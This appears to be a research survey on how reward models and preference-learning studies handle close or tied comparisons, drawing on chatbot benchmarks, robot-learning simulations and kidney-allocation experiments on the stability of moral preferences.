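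| Low or negative gap in a model's scores | Gao and colleagues | Harmful, less so for larger models |
| Low or negative gap in a model's scores | Qi and colleagues | Better than other selections |
| Similar true reward | Mu and colleagues | Wasted questions |
| Equal true error | Bhamidipaty and colleagues | Little effect |

The effect of training on nearly equal pairs depends on how closeness is measured. Low-ranked pairs were harmful in HH-RLHF because many of their labels were probably wrong, while the ties in RENEW included no such labels and made little difference. The choice of measure can also change the result within a single study. When Pang and colleagues used a reward model's scores instead of ratings to find the hard pairs, MixDPO's length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 7.1%, below that of ordinary DPO.

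But the measure doesn't explain the conflict between Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues. The DPO loss rises as the signed gap falls, so one team discards the kind of pair that the other keeps. Both teams used UltraFeedback, but they scored the pairs with different models, and a pair that is difficult for one model may be easy for another. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticizes selection methods for treating quality as a property of the data alone, when it also depends on the model and the training objective.

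None of these experiments sorted pairs by how strongly people said they preferred one answer. They also measured the quality of the resulting behaviour or accuracy, but not whether the learned gaps had the right size. The theory predicts that close pairs help most with getting the size of the gaps right, which is also where the ties in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* made the largest difference.

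## Which comparison conditions studies test

Whether a finding about close pairs applies elsewhere depends on the comparison conditions: how far apart the options were, which answers the judge could give, who the judge was, and how the researchers handled ties. The table below lists these conditions for ten studies, two of which are introduced here. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had robots generate both surroundings and routes so that each question would reveal as much as possible about a person's priorities. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provided simulated judges for testing robot-learning methods.

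| Study | Options | Judge | Size of gaps | "Equal" answers | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Clips of games and robots | People or a program | Not controlled | Allowed, used as half votes | Score in the task |
| Kaufmann and colleagues (MultiPref data) | Chatbot answers | 227 people | Slight or clear, as stated | Allowed, then dropped | Accuracy on benchmarks |
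| Whitfill and Slocum | Chatbot answers | Five people | Stated prices | A price of zero | Predicted prices and choices, chatbot quality |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Answers to the judge's own questions | 87 people | "Same" to "much better" | Allowed, then dropped | Accuracy on new people |
| Kadokawa and colleagues | Robot postures | Five people | True distances, from near zero | "Can't decide" | Share decided, share correct |
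| Bıyık and colleagues | Robot movements | Simulation and people | Chosen by the robot | In simulation only | Learning speed, ease of answering |
| Tung and colleagues | Robot movements | Simulation and people | Chosen by the robot | Not allowed | Accuracy of the reward, people's ratings |
| Lee and colleagues | Robot clips | Simulation | True rewards, any size | In one of six settings, as half votes | Score in the task |
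| Bhamidipaty and colleagues | Predictions in puzzles | Program | True errors, including exact ties | Dropped or used as half votes | Prediction error |
| Pang and colleagues | Chatbot answers | Language models | Rating gaps, including zero | Equal ratings, with an arbitrary winner | Chatbot quality |

Many studies of chatbots and robots have tested comparisons with a fairly clear winner. Researchers have also trained on ties, but these mostly came from programs or models rather than people. In the earlier experiments on tie-aware DPO and half votes, for example, they came from automatic measures, language models or a reward model. Of the seven studies with human judges, only the one by Christiano and colleagues trained on ties that people declared, although a price of zero has much the same effect as a tie in Whitfill and Slocum's data.

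Studies have rarely asked people to judge the same close pair twice. The one repeat test in the table included 29 slight preferences and no ties. Only Kadokawa and colleagues recorded how people's answers change as a known gap between two options shrinks, in a study with five people and one simulated robot.

Almost no studies test high-stakes comparisons either. The survey about which COVID-19 patients to treat first comes closest, but the stakes were high for the patients, not for the people answering. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) covers a field where mistakes are costly, but a fixed rule decides which response is better. If the documents supplied with a question are enough to answer it, the rule checks whether each response attempts an answer, whether the documents support that answer, whether it is correct and whether it is complete, in that order.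 The first difference between the two responses decides which is preferred. If the documents are not enough, the rule checks only whether each response declines to answer, and prefers one that declines over one that doesn't.

This rule left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons with a winner, and the researchers discarded the rest as ties. Two invented answers to an unanswerable question always tie, even if one would do a client far more harm. Even for the pairs with a winner, the labels record only which answer was preferred, not how much was at stake.

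### How many judgments a close pair needs

One reason for these gaps is that it takes many judgments to tell a small preference from an even split. Suppose researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. If a share p of people choose A, they need roughly

n = (0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

independent judgments. They need about 3,100 if 52.5% of people choose A, which is a gap of 0.1 under the Bradley-Terry model. If 73% choose A, which is a gap of 1, they need only about 35.

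Failing to find a preference doesn't show that people are indifferent. To show with similar confidence that the true split is within 2.5 percentage points of 50–50, researchers would need about 3,400 judgments of a single pair, even if the true split is exactly 50–50. If each judgment took a minute, this would cost about 800 dollars at the 14 dollars an hour that participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned.

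An "equal" option barely helps distinguish a small gap in preference from no gap. Under the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 3, people declare a tie 50% of the time when the gap is zero and 49.9% of the time when it is 0.1. As Xing argues, extra votes don't make up for a difference that people overlook either.

A developer doesn't need thousands of votes on every pair, because a reward model can pool data from similar pairs. But a researcher does need that many to find out whether people are indifferent between the two options in a particular pair. Existing data also cover close pairs less well than their size suggests. Few of the chatbot pairs with many votes in Chatbot Arena were closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* attributes this partly to selection, since comparisons with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. On a similar site for computer code, however, 41% of comparisons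 had a split of 60–40 or closer.

### Simulated judges

A simulated judge can answer thousands of questions for free, and researchers know its true reward. Lee and colleagues built theirs for four robot tasks: two kinds of walking, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. When the judge sees two clips, it follows three steps:

1. If even the better clip's total reward is below a "skip" threshold, it gives no answer.
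2. Otherwise, if the two totals differ by less than an "equal" threshold, it answers "equal", which counts as half a vote for each clip.
3. Otherwise, it picks a clip, usually the better one.

Suppose the skip threshold is 5 and the equal threshold is 1. The judge skips clips worth 2 and 4, calls clips worth 8 and 8.6 equal, and chooses between clips worth 8 and 12. The judge skips the first pair because both clips are worth less than 5. How close two clips are in value doesn't affect whether the judge skips them.

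The benchmark has six versions of this judge. One always picks the better clip. Each of the other five differs from it in one way. One chooses with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, one reverses 10% of its answers, one gives more weight to the end of a clip, one skips pairs in which both clips are bad, and one calls two clips equal when they are close in quality.

On hard tasks such as walking on four legs, robots did better with the judge that called close pairs equal, or the one that skipped bad pairs, than with the judge that always picked the better clip, even though that judge answers every question correctly. This is probably because giving each clip in a close pair half a vote stops the reward model from exaggerating tiny differences, as it did in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. Robots often performed poorly with the judges that made mistakes.

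These results depend on several assumptions about people. The "equal" judge always calls two clips equal when the gap between them is just below a threshold, and always picks the better clip when the gap is just above it. The people in Kadokawa and colleagues' test shifted more gradually from calling ties to choosing winners, and they sometimes chose a winner even at the smallest gaps. The simulated judge also detects every difference in reward, so it never calls two clips equal because it missed something. Each version of the judge changes only one thing, so none both declares ties and makes mistakes, though Lee and colleagues point out that researchers could easily combine the changes.

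Later work has concentrated on the judge that reverses answers at random. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used it in six robot tasks to test a method for finding wrong labels. The paper's notation includes "equal" labels, but this judge never gives any. The method looks for labels that conflict with the reward model's prediction, and discards or reverses those that conflict most. For a label that picks a winner, the size of the conflict is the Bradley-Terry loss, so a wrong label stands out when the gap in learned reward between the two options is large but not when it is near zero. The method can therefore catch random mistakes on clear pairs but not mistakes on close pairs, where people make most of theirs.

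### Tests without ties

Researchers also leave close pairs out of the data they use to evaluate reward models. *DualEval* (2026), for example, checks two reward models against human choices only on pairs with a decisive winner. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removes close pairs twice. Before anyone judged the answers, a language model picked 15 of each participant's 100 pairs, favouring those with large differences. The researchers then tested their reward model only on pairs where participants judged one answer "much better". It predicted 72.8% of these preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. The test didn't measure how well the reward model predicts slight preferences, or whether it gives similar scores to answers that people called equal.

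*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested models both with and without ties. Three doctoral students compared pairs of AI-generated texts, images, videos, sounds and 3D objects, judging each pair by a written criterion, and could call a pair tied. The researchers discarded pairs on which the students' preferences conflicted, leaving 3,725.

The best commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with the students on 76.7% of pairs when the test left out ties, and on 66.5% when it included them and the model could answer "tie". These percentages are averages over the types of task. Working back from the scores on each type to the number of pairs, we find that about 12% of all pairs were ties and that Claude got about 1,955 pairs right in both settings. Either it labeled no ties correctly, or it lost as many correct winners as it gained correct ties.

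Many reward models give each answer a score and can't predict a tie. For these, Jin and colleagues counted a score gap below a threshold as a tie, and used the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the test itself. Even with this advantage, their own scoring model got only about eight more pairs right than it would have if it had predicted no ties. Predicting a tie improves expected accuracy only if a tie is more likely than a preference for the higher-scoring answer. Small gaps in the learned scores almost never indicated ties that reliably.

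### A test with several right answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of reward models with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the model must score the single right answer above three wrong ones. The sixth domain, called Ties, has 102 prompts with any number of right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Malik and colleagues wrote these prompts, with help from AI models, so that the right answers are equally correct, but people have not necessarily judged them equally good.

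A reward model passes the accuracy part of a Ties prompt if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. It passes the margin part if the lowest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one by more than the spread among the right answers' scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the weights as 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for margin. The table applies these weights to invented scores for the rainbow question, where pink is the wrong answer.

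| Red | Green | Blue | Pink | Lead over pink | Spread of right answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

In the third row, the model scores red 4 points above blue and still gets full marks on the test. If a developer trained a chatbot on these scores with a drift penalty of β = 1, the best policy would multiply the odds of answering red instead of blue by about 55.

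Viswanathan and colleagues report that Ties makes up one sixteenth of the total score, while Malik and colleagues describe the total as a plain average of the six domains, which makes the share one sixth. The published scores support one sixth. For example, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b scored 90.1 on Ties and 87.2, 54.4, 72.7, 91.3 and 96.8 in the other five domains. The plain average is 82.1, which matches its published total. With a weight of one sixteenth for Ties, the total would be 81.1.

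A high overall score doesn't guarantee a high score on Ties. Of the 21 leading models listed, the one with the highest overall score ranked tenth on Ties.

Some researchers leave out the Ties domain of RewardBench 2. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote reusable instructions for language models that judge answers. They excluded Ties from their tests because they asked the judge to pick the one best answer. On the other five domains, the instructions raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 57.0% to 70.5%. We don't know whether the instructions also made the model rate equally good answers differently.

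Yue and colleagues also ran a test on questions about health, another high-stakes field. They generated answers until two differed by at least 0.1 on a scale with a maximum of 1, which excluded closer pairs. Most of the judges still showed no significant improvement, which the researchers attribute partly to how hard the remaining answers were to tell apart.

### Different scores for equally good answers

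Viswanathan and colleagues call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good answers. One of their prompts is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, an open reward model, scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Juan Sebastián Cabal at −15.4, although both won titles there. It scored Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles with Cabal, at −19.3. That was below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who did not win.

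Two answers count as tied if their scores differ by less than a chosen tolerance. "Discriminative ability" is the chance that the better of two answers leads by more than the tolerance. "Specificity" is the chance that two equally good answers count as tied. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83% on the Wimbledon question, but a specificity of only 25%.

A reward model can rank answers perfectly and still be oversensitive. Suppose answers come in quality levels one point apart, and the model adds to each score an error drawn uniformly from between −0.5 and 0.5. A better answer then always scores higher, but two equally good answers almost never get the same score. For two neighbouring levels and a tolerance ε below 1, discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε).

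| Tolerance | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% |
| 0.67 | 78% | 89% |

The average of the two measures never exceeds 83%. But if there are only two levels, good and bad, a developer can make both measures perfect by replacing every score above the midpoint with 1 and every other score with 0. This works because the errors are too small to move an answer's score across the midpoint. Real errors can be larger, as Farah's score shows.

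In practice, nobody knows where the levels are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate how uncertain each score is by running the reward model four times while randomly switching off 2% of its network. They put answers in the same group only if every pair in the group is likely enough to be nearly equal. For Skywork V1, this means at least an 80% probability that the two scores are within 10 points of each other. Two answers whose scores each have a standard deviation of 3 can share a group if the scores differ by 6, which gives a probability of 83%, but not if they differ by 8, which gives 68%. The groups then get rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on, in order of their average score.

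Each cell in the table gives the result on the Ties prompts before and after grouping, with a tolerance of 10% of the spread of each prompt's scores.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Official Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 67.7 → 45.1 |
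| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 49.4 → 43.7 |

Grouping made every model less oversensitive but lowered every official score. A model gets no accuracy credit for a prompt if even one wrong answer is grouped with a right one. Which result matters more depends on whether a developer is more worried about missing an error or reporting a preference where none exists.

Grouping also discards the size of real differences. If a dangerous answer, a mediocre one and a good one are in three separate groups, their rewards are 1, 2 and 3, so the step from dangerous to mediocre adds only as much reward as the step from mediocre to good. A weak but real preference between two answers is lost if they are in the same group.

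### What oversensitivity does in training

Viswanathan and colleagues trained chatbots with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward for several answers to the same prompt. Even when all the answers are equally good, any difference in their rewards pushes the chatbot towards the higher-rewarded ones. If the differences follow a pattern, such as higher rewards for cautious wording, the chatbot can learn that pattern.

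One study trained reward models on two kinds of preferences, then used their rewards to train a small Llama model. In 80% or 90% of the pairs, one answer followed the user's instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, both answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used words like "possibly" and "maybe". When these hedging pairs made up 20% of the data, the Llama model first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedging. Given a riddle, it ended up repeating "possibly". With grouped rewards, it hedged much less and stayed good at following instructions.

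They also trained the Llama model with the four existing reward models and tested it on mathematics and instruction following. Grouped rewards did better than the original scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and in the other 14 they did not do worse by more than one standard deviation. This standard is lenient, since each result comes from only three runs. In one of the 14, the average score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one run with grouped rewards failed. The failed run also made the standard deviation so large that the drop did not exceed it.

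Some of the improvements only made training less harmful. With a low drift penalty, training on the original GRM scores lowered the Llama model's result on the same problems from 47.2% to 39.5%, while training on grouped rewards lowered it to 45.9%. All of these experiments used the same Llama model and training method, so the benefit may differ with other models or methods.

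## What untested conditions mean when a learned reward guides decisions

Suppose a person ranks three outcomes as good, mediocre and catastrophic, and an AI system must choose an action for them. The risky action gives the good outcome 95% of the time and the catastrophe 5% of the time. The safe action always gives the mediocre outcome. Kaufmann and colleagues use a choice of this kind to explain why the strength of preferences matters. If good is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, the risky action is worth 0.95 on average. The system should take the risk if the mediocre outcome is worth 0.90, and play safe if it is worth 0.97. The person's ranking is the same in both cases, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which action is better. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem about trade-offs between prompts rests on the same limitation of ordinal data.

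The risk is worth taking only if the gap in value between a good outcome and a mediocre one is more than 1/19 of the gap between a mediocre outcome and a catastrophic one. This ratio is 1/9 if the mediocre outcome is worth 0.90 and about 1/32 if it is worth 0.97, so the risk is worth taking in the first case but not in the second.

A Bradley-Terry model can rarely measure such a ratio. Suppose people choose good over mediocre 75% of the time, or at odds of 3 to 1. The safe action is right only if the gap between mediocre and catastrophic is more than 19 times the gap between good and mediocre. People would then have to choose mediocre over catastrophic at odds of more than 3¹⁹ to 1, or about 1.2 billion to 1, which no dataset could show. One careless click in a million answers would make the model rank the risky action higher, however much people fear the catastrophe.

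If the good and mediocre outcomes are close in value, the decision can depend on a tiny difference in how often people choose the good one. Suppose the gap between mediocre and catastrophic is 3. The safe action is then right if the gap between good and mediocre is 0.1, in which case 52.5% of people choose the good outcome, whereas the risky action is right if that gap is 0.2, in which case 55% do. Researchers would need about 1,600 judgments of that pair for this difference to be twice the standard error.

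### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

Even a perfect measure of preference strength might not determine what someone chooses when outcomes are uncertain, because people with equally strong preferences can differ in how willing they are to gamble. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981) describes someone who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin flip between eight oranges and none. The flip gives four oranges on average, so economists would usually call this person risk-averse. But if going from none to three matters as much to them as going from three to eight, three oranges are halfway in value between the flip's two results, and a dislike of risk isn't needed to explain the indifference.

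Dyer and Sarin therefore use two functions. The value function v measures the strength of preferences between certain outcomes, and the utility function u predicts choices between gambles. If the two agree, the person is "relatively risk neutral". One simple form of relative risk aversion, with outcomes scaled from 0 to 1, is

u = (1 − e^(−kv)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

where a higher k means more aversion to risk. Suppose two people both give the mediocre outcome a value of 0.90. The first is relatively risk neutral and should take the risky action. The second has k = 2, so the utility of the mediocre outcome is 0.965 and the safe action is better. Both would give the same answer if asked how much better the good outcome is.

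Some theorists think the two functions should be the same. Dyer and Sarin attribute this view to John Harsanyi, and report that Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn rejected it because the theory of preference strength doesn't cover risk. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain that other theorists doubt that judgments of strength mean anything, because these judgments don't correspond to any choice. They cite the economist Mark Machina, who wrote that if asked which of two improvements he preferred more strongly, he would ask what the question meant.

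Asking for a price makes the question clearer. But according to Dyer and Sarin, prices measure strength of preference properly only if the value of an improvement doesn't depend on how much money the person has, and the value of money doesn't depend on the outcome. Whitfill and Slocum's prices for chatbot answers therefore don't automatically give the utilities needed for risky choices.

The most direct method is to ask people about gambles. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* describes earlier research that used such questions. A researcher could offer a choice between the mediocre outcome and a gamble that gives the good outcome with probability p and the catastrophe otherwise. The value of p that makes the person indifferent is the utility of the mediocre outcome. Finding it requires asking about choices the person finds nearly equal. Someone asked only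 about p = 0.5 and p = 0.999 might find both choices easy, but the utility could be anywhere in between.

### Letting people flip a coin for a kidney

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when people don't have to choose. They showed online participants 15 pairs of imaginary patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 60 had to pick a patient, while another of 62 could also answer "flip a coin".

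The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%. The table shows how the result depends on how these answers are handled. For each question, the "majority patient" is the one who got more votes. The last column treats all 15 questions as a single pair.

| Answers used | Votes for majority / minority patient | Majority share | Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choices | 751 / 149 | 83.4% | 1.6 |
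| Coin allowed, coin flips dropped | 581 / 74 | 88.7% | 2.1 |
| Coin allowed, coin flips as half votes | 718.5 / 211.5 | 77.3% | 1.2 |

Neither treatment reproduced the forced choices, and both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). However, the test overstated the certainty because it treated all of a person's answers as independent.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who would have flipped a coin must have picked the majority patient when they had to choose. So their choices differed both from the random tie-breaking assumed when using half votes and from the choices of people who had a clear view.

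On some questions, people who had to choose a patient seem to have broken ties almost unanimously. On the tenth, 22 people chose one patient, five chose the other and 35 chose to flip a coin. When there was no coin option, 54 of 60 chose the first patient. McElfresh and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who must choose overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most prefer to flip a coin if they can.

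These people may slightly prefer the lighter drinker, but they don't think that preference should decide who gets the kidney. If the 62 people had each made the decision in the tenth question, the less popular patient would have received the kidney about 36% of the time, counting half of the coin flips in that patient's favor. A system that always picks the patient with the higher learned reward would never choose that patient.

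### Why people chose the coin

In a second experiment, 132 people each gave 40 answers, with the option to flip a coin. Twenty-six people never used that option. For each of the others, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to half of the person's answers and tested them on the other half.

Their five models of indecision each assumed a different reason for flipping the coin. The model in which people flip when the patients are close in value fitted 29 people best. Another 22 seemed to flip when both patients had a strong claim, and eight when both had a weak one. Eleven were best described by the odd rule of flipping when the patients were far apart in value. The last model, in which people flip unless one patient is better in every respect, was not the best fit for anyone. A neural network fitted 30 people best, but for a typical participant it predicted new answers worse than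 guessing.

The evidence about individuals is weak. On new answers, the closeness model typically gave the person's actual response a probability of about 43%, compared with 44% for the model of two strong claims and 41% for a standard choice model. Twenty answers are too few to establish the reason for a person's coin flips. Still, closeness was the best explanation for fewer than a third of the participants, so a developer shouldn't assume that every coin flip means a gap near zero.

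### Whether people repeat their moral choices

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to make similar decisions about which patient should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared every time. In the larger of two studies, these six appeared twice per session, and 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. The researchers varied the order in which the patients and their features were shown, to make the repeated pairs harder to recognize.

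Stability was measured as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who guessed every time would score about 59% over 20 answers.

| Pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three clear pairs | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| First contested pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second contested pair | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third contested pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |

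Answers on the second contested pair were almost evenly split, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the answers would learn a gap of only about 0.1 between the two options. But individuals answered far more consistently than they would have if they were indifferent, which means that most had a preference and that they disagreed with one another.

Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much priority each person gave to each patient. People's answers to the contested pairs were more stable when the two patients' estimated priorities were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. People also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on the second contested pair. Response times may be more informative here than they were for chatbot answers because the patients' descriptions are short.

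The researchers then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models trained on different sessions from the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session. When a program answered by a fixed rule, models trained on its different sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time, so people's inconsistency accounts for perhaps nine percentage points of the disagreement between their own sessions.

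The participants had no personal stake in the decisions, and doctors or patients might answer more consistently. Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey can be enough when preferences are clear, or when stability of 80% to 90% is acceptable. For decisions as serious as allocating kidneys, they recommend repeating difficult questions.

### Agreement on clear pairs and disagreement on contested ones

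Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave pairs from this experiment to several language models. The models almost always matched people's choices on the clear pairs, but on several contested pairs most of them chose the patient whom most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity. A developer who tested only clear pairs would have missed almost all of this difference.

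The models also rarely chose to flip a coin. When the researchers replaced this option with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", they rarely chose those either. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Training on 3,960 human decisions from *Indecision Modeling* made four smaller models better at predicting people's choices. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 45% to 66% accuracy when flipping a coin was an option. The trained models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were on questions where the person had picked a patient, and they missed over 75% of the people's flips. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the models saw only the descriptions of the patients, and two people can respond differently to the same pair.

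Interviews with 20 people about their kidney allocation decisions, reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), suggest what a reward model may miss. Several people ignored small differences even in features they considered important. One dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time, and also treated having one child or two as equivalent because losing a parent is terrible either way. Four people changed their minds about which features mattered as they talked, and six were unsure of their judgments. Twenty interviews can't show how common these patterns are, but they show that a small difference can have no effect on someone's deliberate judgment.

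A model that learns from large differences may still give weight to small ones. Suppose it learns to add 3 points to a patient's score for ten more years on the waiting list, with each month counting equally. One extra month then adds 0.025 points. If two patients are otherwise equal, a system that picks the higher score will always choose the one who has waited a month longer.

### What clear pairs can establish

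If a reward model orders clear pairs correctly, a developer has reason to trust it on similar clear pairs. This result gives little evidence about which of two close options is better, how much better it is, or whether people want the system to choose at all, and it doesn't rule out that the model is oversensitive.

Close pairs become more common as a system considers more options. If the rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve, the better of two random answers leads by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best of 500 leads the second best by only about 0.3. A reward model tested on randomly chosen pairs may therefore often be used on harder ones.

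Often this does no harm. If two dinner recipes are almost equally good for everyone who will eat them, choosing the worse one makes almost no difference to them. Boerstler and colleagues give the similar example of someone who wavers between fruit and a candy bar. But they note that a decision isn't harmless just because the person making it is indifferent, since the two kidney patients are certainly not indifferent.

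A slight bias can matter a great deal when a system applies it to many people. If annotators break ties in favour of lighter drinkers, the system may reject heavier drinkers in every close case, although no annotator thought the difference important. A difference that annotators overlook, such as a fatal drug interaction, can do serious harm even in a single case. In a risky choice, a small error in how much better a good outcome is than a mediocre one can lead the system to accept a 5% chance of catastrophe, which would result in about 500 catastrophes over 10,000 such choices.

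### Responses to uncertain preferences

Offering a tie answer is the easiest precaution, and *Indecision Modeling* shows that it can change the apparent preference considerably. But a single "equal" button would combine several reasons for a tie. With separate answers for "equally good", "I can't judge" and "I would rather not decide", the developer could tell which ties to treat as small gaps, although none of these answers would reveal a hidden difference.

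A system can also choose at random when the learned gap is below some tolerance. If the learned gaps are accurate, this lowers the expected reward by at most half the tolerance, and it prevents the same kind of patient from losing every close case. Training a policy with a drift penalty doesn't reliably randomize close cases, since with β = 0.02, a learned gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 148. But randomizing is a poor response when the learned reward misses a danger in one of the treatments, because the system would choose that treatment half the time.

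Deferring to a person makes more sense when that person can investigate further. Most of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought AI could help with kidney decisions, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, and many wanted a human to make the final decision. But if the person has no new information, deferring may only replace the model's arbitrary choice with an arbitrary human one. The stability of answers to the second contested pair suggests that the same person would decide differently on another occasion about one time in five.

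Another approach is to choose the option that does best under the least favourable preferences consistent with a person's answers. The study of COVID-19 policies used this worst-case rule. Of the 155 people who preferred one of two final recommendations, about 61% preferred the one based on carefully selected questions to the one based on random questions. Both recommendations used the worst-case rule, so the experiment tested how the questions were chosen, not the rule.

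The rule's choice can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose we set the good outcome at 1 and catastrophe at 0, and a person's answers show only that the mediocre outcome is worth between 0.90 and 0.97. The safe action could then be worth as little as 0.90, so the rule picks the risky action, which is worth 0.95. If we instead set the mediocre outcome at 0 and the good one at 1, the same preferences put catastrophe between −9 and about −32. The risky action could then be worth as little as −0.67, so the rule picks the safe action, which is always worth 0.

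Reporting a reward model's accuracy by the size of the gap between the two options would show how well it handles close pairs, whatever the developer does about them. The table compares two invented models with the same overall accuracy on a test in which 80% of the pairs are clear.

| Model | Clear pairs | Close pairs | Test with 80% clear pairs | Use with 20% clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
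| First | 98% | 58% | 90% | 66% |
| Second | 92% | 82% | 90% | 84% |

The developer has to define the gap without using the reward model's own scores, for example by asking people to rate how strong their preferences are or to judge some pairs again. Repeated judgments also show the highest accuracy a model could reach. On the contested kidney pairs, even a model that always predicted each person's usual choice would match only about 86% to 88% of their answers.
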